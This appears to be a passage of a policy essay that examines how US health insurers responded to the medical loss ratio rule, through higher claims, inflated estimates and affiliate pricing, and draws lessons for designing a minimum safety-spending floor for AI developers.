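The ratio limits an insurer's margin as a percentage, not in dollars. At a minimum of 80 percent, $80 of claims allows $100 of premiums and leaves $20 for overhead and profit. If claims rise to $88, the insurer can charge $110 and keep $22. If the minimum is *k* and claims are *C*, the most it can keep is

margin = *C* × (1 − *k*) / *k*

When *k* is 0.8, the insurer's margin can be at most 25 cents for every dollar of claims. The insurer gets a larger margin only if customers will pay a higher premium.

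An insurer can also profit from higher claims when premiums stay the same. *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) studies this incentive. Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums, pays $79 in claims and has $10 of overhead, including 50 cents for negotiators who reduce its hospital bills by $1. After refunding $1 to meet the 80% minimum, it earns $10. If it dismisses the negotiators, claims rise to $80, no refund is due and it earns $10.50. Without the rule, it would keep the negotiators, because it would earn $11 with them and $10.50 without them.

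PG&E's shareholders gained when the company spent less than its rates allowed. An insurer just below the minimum has an incentive to spend more, because any further saving on claims goes to its customers. Economists know this problem from electricity and telephone companies, which had reason to inflate their costs when regulators let them earn a return on whatever they spent.

Harrington (2013), in *Medical Loss Ratio Regulation under the Affordable Care Act*, also points out that an insurer has to set premiums before it knows how many customers will fall ill. Suppose it charges $100 and claims are equally likely to be $75 or $85. When claims are $75 it must refund $5, but when they are $85 it pays the extra $5 itself, so its average margin falls from $20 to $17.50. Harrington says some insurers may charge higher premiums as a result. Averaging the ratio over three years reduces this risk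 but does not remove it.

### Claims rose and premiums barely moved

The study's 2018 draft uses accounts that insurers filed with state regulators from 2005 to 2013, excluding California. Cicala and colleagues averaged each insurer's ratio over the five years before the rule, then compared insurers below the minimum with those already above it. They grouped nonprofits with the insurers above the minimum because they considered nonprofits exempt. Among the 184 insurers selling individual policies, the group below the minimum had spent 71 percent of premiums on claims, and the other group had spent 87 percent.

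The table shows how far the first group departed from its earlier trend, relative to the second.

| Year | Medical loss ratio | Claims per customer | Premiums per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | +6.6 points | +4.8% | −3.6% |
| 2012 | +8.2 points | +9.5% | −1.0% |
| 2013 | +9.4 points | +11.2% | −0.8% |

Over the three years, the ratio rose by an average of 7.3 points, close to the roughly eight points by which these insurers had fallen short. Claims rose by an average of 6.8 percent. None of the changes in premiums was distinguishable from zero. When the researchers accounted for how far below the minimum each insurer had started, they found a clear drop in premiums in 2011, but it faded over the next two years. They suggest that insurers can lower prices quickly, while their costs take longer to rise.

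For employers' policies, claims rose by about 2 percent and premiums did not change, but these estimates are less reliable because the older accounts combine small and large employers.

Other parts of the health reform also took effect around 2011, including a right for people under 26 to stay on their parents' insurance. Cicala and colleagues therefore checked whether the low-ratio insurers had attracted sicker customers. Even if these insurers' enrolment had grown by 20 percent, near the top of the plausible range, the new customers would have had to be 42 percent sicker than existing ones to explain the rise in claims.

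Relabelling cannot explain much of it either. Insurers spent only about 1 percent of premiums on quality improvement, and their administrative costs fell by far less money than their claims rose. Unlike the Chinese companies that renamed office costs as research, these insurers met their ratio mostly with real payments for care. Their behavior is closer to means-ends decoupling, because they did what the rule required without achieving its main aim.

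The rule failed to lower premiums, but it may have given some customers better value. Before the rule, the low-ratio insurers spent about $1,645 a year on each individual customer's care, so a 6.8 percent increase is roughly $112. Patients gained if that money paid for more generous coverage, which would have reduced their own bills, but not if it went to hospitals that charged more for the same treatment. The accounts do not show which happened, though Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase probably reduced what patients paid themselves.

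### Why other estimates look better

The federal agency that administers the rule has reported large savings for consumers. It calculates what premiums would have been with current claims and the old ratios, which assumes that the rule did not affect claims. Suppose an insurer now pays $80 in claims and charges $100, and its old ratio was 75 percent. By the agency's method, the premium would have been $106.67, so the customer has saved $6.67. But if claims would have been only $75 without the rule, the old ratio implies a premium of $100 and the customer has saved nothing.

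Earlier academic studies also looked more favourable, including one from the Urban Institute with "Increased Efficiency and Value to Consumers" in its title. Cicala and colleagues note that these studies used data from 2010 to 2012 and found higher ratios, especially among for-profit insurers and in the individual market. The newer study found the same increase. The main difference is that the earlier studies were less able to explain it, because they had only one year of data from before the rule. An insurer whose customers were unusually healthy in 2010 would have had a low ratio that year and a higher one in 2011 even without the rule. The newer study's nine years of data make it easier to separate such a rebound from the rule's effect.

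### Unpaid bills and quality improvement

Most of the extra spending was real, but some insurers also adjusted their accounts. At the end of each year, an insurer has to estimate what it owes for treatment that has not yet been billed. Suppose it has collected $100 million, paid $70 million in claims and expects another $8 million in bills. Its ratio is 78 percent and it owes customers $2 million. If it reports an estimate of $10 million instead, its ratio reaches 80 percent and it owes them nothing.

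Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk (2018) found in *Accounting Discretion and Regulation* that insurers consistently overstated these estimates when accurate ones would have required refunds. ThinkAdvisor's *Some Health Insurers Fudged Medical Spending Numbers* (2021) reports that about 14 percent of insurers did so before 2016, compared with an earlier estimate of 20 percent. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Insurers are overestimating costs, lowering rebates owed to policyholders*, Eastman puts the cost to policyholders at hundreds of millions of dollars.

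Eckles suggests counting only claims that insurers have paid, or making them return the money when an estimate proves too high. The second remedy would also suit AI. A developer could sign a contract in December for $300 million of safety compute, count it towards that year's minimum, and then use only half of it. A regulator that checked again a year later could add the unused $150 million to the next year's requirement.

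Insurers could also raise their ratios by counting administrative costs as quality improvement. That category covers work such as preventing hospital readmissions and reducing medical errors, and Congress included it so that insurers would not cut this work to save on overhead. Because many costs can look like quality improvement, an insurer with a ratio of 79 percent could reach 80 by reclassifying administrative costs equal to 1 percent of its premiums, including part of the rent for the office where its nurses answer calls. In 2022 the federal government limited the category to spending directly related to improving care, which excludes general overhead like this rent.

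That experience supports defining safety work narrowly where it shares staff and equipment with the rest of a company. The sums were small for insurers because claims made up almost all of the numerator, but they would be larger for AI developers, whose spending on monitoring, security and post-training could exceed their spending on dedicated safety research.

### Profit booked as care

Many insurers now belong to companies that also own clinics, pharmacies or the firms that manage drug benefits. When an insurer pays one of these affiliates, the whole payment, including the affiliate's profit, counts as spending on care. The parent company can therefore avoid a refund by raising the price its insurer pays its clinics.

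The example below uses an 80 percent minimum. The clinics provide the same care in both cases.

| | Clinics charge the market price | Clinics charge 20% more |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $100 | $100 |
| Paid to outside doctors and hospitals | $50 | $50 |
| Paid to the parent's own clinics | $25 | $30 |
| Medical loss ratio | 75% | 80% |
| Refund to customers | $5 | $0 |
| Insurer's profit after $10 of overhead | $10 | $10 |
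| Clinics' profit after $22 of costs | $3 | $8 |
| Parent company's profit | $13 | $18 |

The insurer's own profit is the same in both columns, so an auditor who looked only at its accounts would see no gain from the higher price.

Richard Frank and Conrad Milhaupt have studied this practice in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover mostly older people. The minimum ratio for these plans is 85 percent. In *Profits, medical loss ratios, and the ownership structure of Medicare Advantage plans*, published by Brookings, they found that Kaiser's health plan sent 71 percent of its spending to other parts of Kaiser in 2019. Its Medicare Advantage business reported a small loss, while Kaiser's hospitals made $3.73 billion from all their patients. An insurer's margin can therefore reveal little about the profits of the whole group, though these figures do not show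 that Kaiser inflated its prices.

UnitedHealthcare, the largest American health insurer, sent 17 percent of its spending to affiliates in 2019, more than double the 2016 share, according to Brookings' *Related businesses and preservation of Medicare's Medical Loss Ratio rules*.

Frank and Milhaupt could not see the prices that companies charge their own insurers, so they looked for indirect evidence. In Brookings' *Medicare Advantage spending, medical loss ratios, and related businesses*, they found that plans sending ten percentage points more of their spending to affiliates spent about $140, or 1.4 percent, more per member. That is enough to raise a plan's ratio by 1.3 points, which could move it from just below the minimum to just above it.

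The researchers stress that this association may have other causes. They also found that plans that relied more on affiliates generally had lower ratios, which fits the suspicion less well. Owning clinics can also save money, for example by making it easier for doctors and insurers to share records. The evidence shows that companies have the opportunity and a motive to inflate these prices, but not how often they do it.

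### UnitedHealth and Optum

Newer price data give a more direct view of UnitedHealth Group, which owns both UnitedHealthcare and Optum. Optum employs or is affiliated with more than 90,000 physicians. It had $253 billion of revenue in 2024, 60 percent of it from inside the group, according to *Optum physicians are paid 17% more than peers* in Becker's ASC Review.

*UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* (Arnold and Fulton, 2025) uses prices that insurers must now publish. It compares UnitedHealthcare's prices with those its rivals pay the same kinds of practice, because Optum's doctors might charge more if they are better or work in expensive cities. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices 62 percent more than rival insurers did, and other practices 38 percent more. Dividing 1.62 by 1.38 gives about 1.17, so Optum received about 17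 percent extra beyond UnitedHealthcare's generally higher prices. Where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the market, the extra was 61 percent.

If UnitedHealthcare paid 17 percent too much on 17 percent of its medical spending, the excess would be about 2.5 percent of claims. That would add roughly two points to the ratio of an insurer near the 85 percent minimum. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines 2019 spending on all affiliates with 2024 prices for doctors treating privately insured patients.

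UnitedHealth called the study "flat-out wrong" and said it paid Optum in line with other providers, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). It also criticised the sample and the study's funders, which Fierce Healthcare's *Study suggests UnitedHealthcare pays Optum docs more than other providers* identifies as Arnold Ventures and the Commonwealth Fund. The funding is relevant, but it does not explain the price gap.

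The motive is harder to establish. Arnold and Fulton say UnitedHealth may be getting around the medical loss ratio, but may also be making it harder for independent practices to compete. Researchers could learn more by checking whether the gap is wider in states where UnitedHealthcare would otherwise fall just short of its minimum.

An insurer that owns clinics can also raise costs for other insurers. According to Becker's ASC Review's *Optum ASC acquisitions tied to price increases for rival insurers*, a study found that rival insurers paid higher prices at surgery centres after Optum bought them. The study found no significant change in where doctors referred patients. Rivals near their own minimum ratio would have less reason to resist the higher prices, because those payments count as spending on care.

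Frank and Milhaupt want insurers to disclose what they pay their affiliates, and regulators to compare those payments with what unrelated companies would charge. Tax authorities already do this with multinational companies. Medicare publishes fees for doctors and hospitals that could serve as a benchmark, but no similar list exists for managing drug benefits. American Institutes for Research (2026) still found too little data on ownership and prices in Medicare Advantage.

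### What the rule achieved

Insurers had refunded nearly $2.8 billion to customers by the end of 2015. They paid more than $1 billion of that for 2011, or about $35 per person with an individual policy and $10 per person covered through an employer. The share of individual customers whose insurer spent less than 80 percent of premiums on claims fell from 52 percent in 2010 to 30 percent in 2013.

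Administrative costs per individual customer also fell by about 14 percent among the low-ratio insurers, although Cicala and colleagues have only one earlier year for comparison. Congress wanted these costs to fall, but some of the saving may have come from employing fewer people to negotiate prices and check claims, which would help explain why medical costs rose.

The federal rule was much stronger than the state rules before it. Twenty-nine states had a minimum, but half of these were 65 percent or lower. Even in states that required at least 75 percent, more than 40 percent of individual coverage fell short in 2010. State officials often approved premiums based on forecasts of claims and did not check what insurers later spent. The federal law set common definitions, required public reports and made insurers pay when their actual spending fell short. Those reports also helped researchers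 discover the overstated estimates.

Enforcement is stricter in Medicare Advantage. A plan whose ratio is below 85 percent must repay the government. After three years below the minimum it cannot enrol new members, and after five it can lose its contract. The government has barred eight plans from enrolling members since 2020, including four from UnitedHealthcare, according to the Center for American Progress. Large insurers therefore sometimes miss the minimum, even if they use affiliates to help meet it.

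### What a safety floor would share

Medical claims are easier to verify than safety research. A claim lists a patient, a date and a treatment, so an auditor can compare it with the clinic's own record of the bill and ask the patient whether the visit took place. An auditor can learn from a developer's computer logs that an experiment ran for 10,000 chip-hours, but not whether its purpose was safety. Insurers' accounts could still be distorted where bills had not arrived, where overhead supported several activities, or where one company owned both the buyer and the seller.

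The last problem would matter for AI because some developers get their chips from a parent company or a major investor. Google DeepMind, for example, uses chips run by its parent, Google, which could charge it more for safety compute than for other compute. Measuring the floor in hours on comparable chips would make these internal prices irrelevant. Regulators could also compare internal prices with what cloud companies charge unrelated customers.

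A safety floor would not limit profit to a percentage of costs, so a developer could not raise its permitted profit by making safety research more expensive. But it would still have little reason to save money. Suppose the hypothetical developer from the first section has to spend 10 percent of its $8 billion research budget, or $800 million, on safety. If its staff find a way to run $200 million of tests for $150 million, it must still spend the other $50 million on safety. A good manager would use the money for more safety research, but an indifferent one might keep paying $200 million for the tests.

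The two rules also differ in who would receive the money when a company falls short. Insurers refund premiums to the customers the law is meant to help. Many of the people at risk from AI have never bought anything from a developer, so a refund to customers would make little sense. A developer that missed its floor by $50 million could instead pay that amount into a fund for outside safety research.

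An insurer that pays a refund owes no further penalty under the main rule, although *Do Health Insurers Manage Their Medical Loss Ratios?* (Plummer and Wempe, 2021) notes that insurers may want to avoid the paperwork and bad publicity of a refund. Similarly, a developer that owed only the shortfall would lose no more money by paying it into the fund than by doing the research itself. If it needed its chips and researchers to keep up with a rival, it would probably pay. A charge of $1.50 for each missing dollar would give it a reason to do the research.
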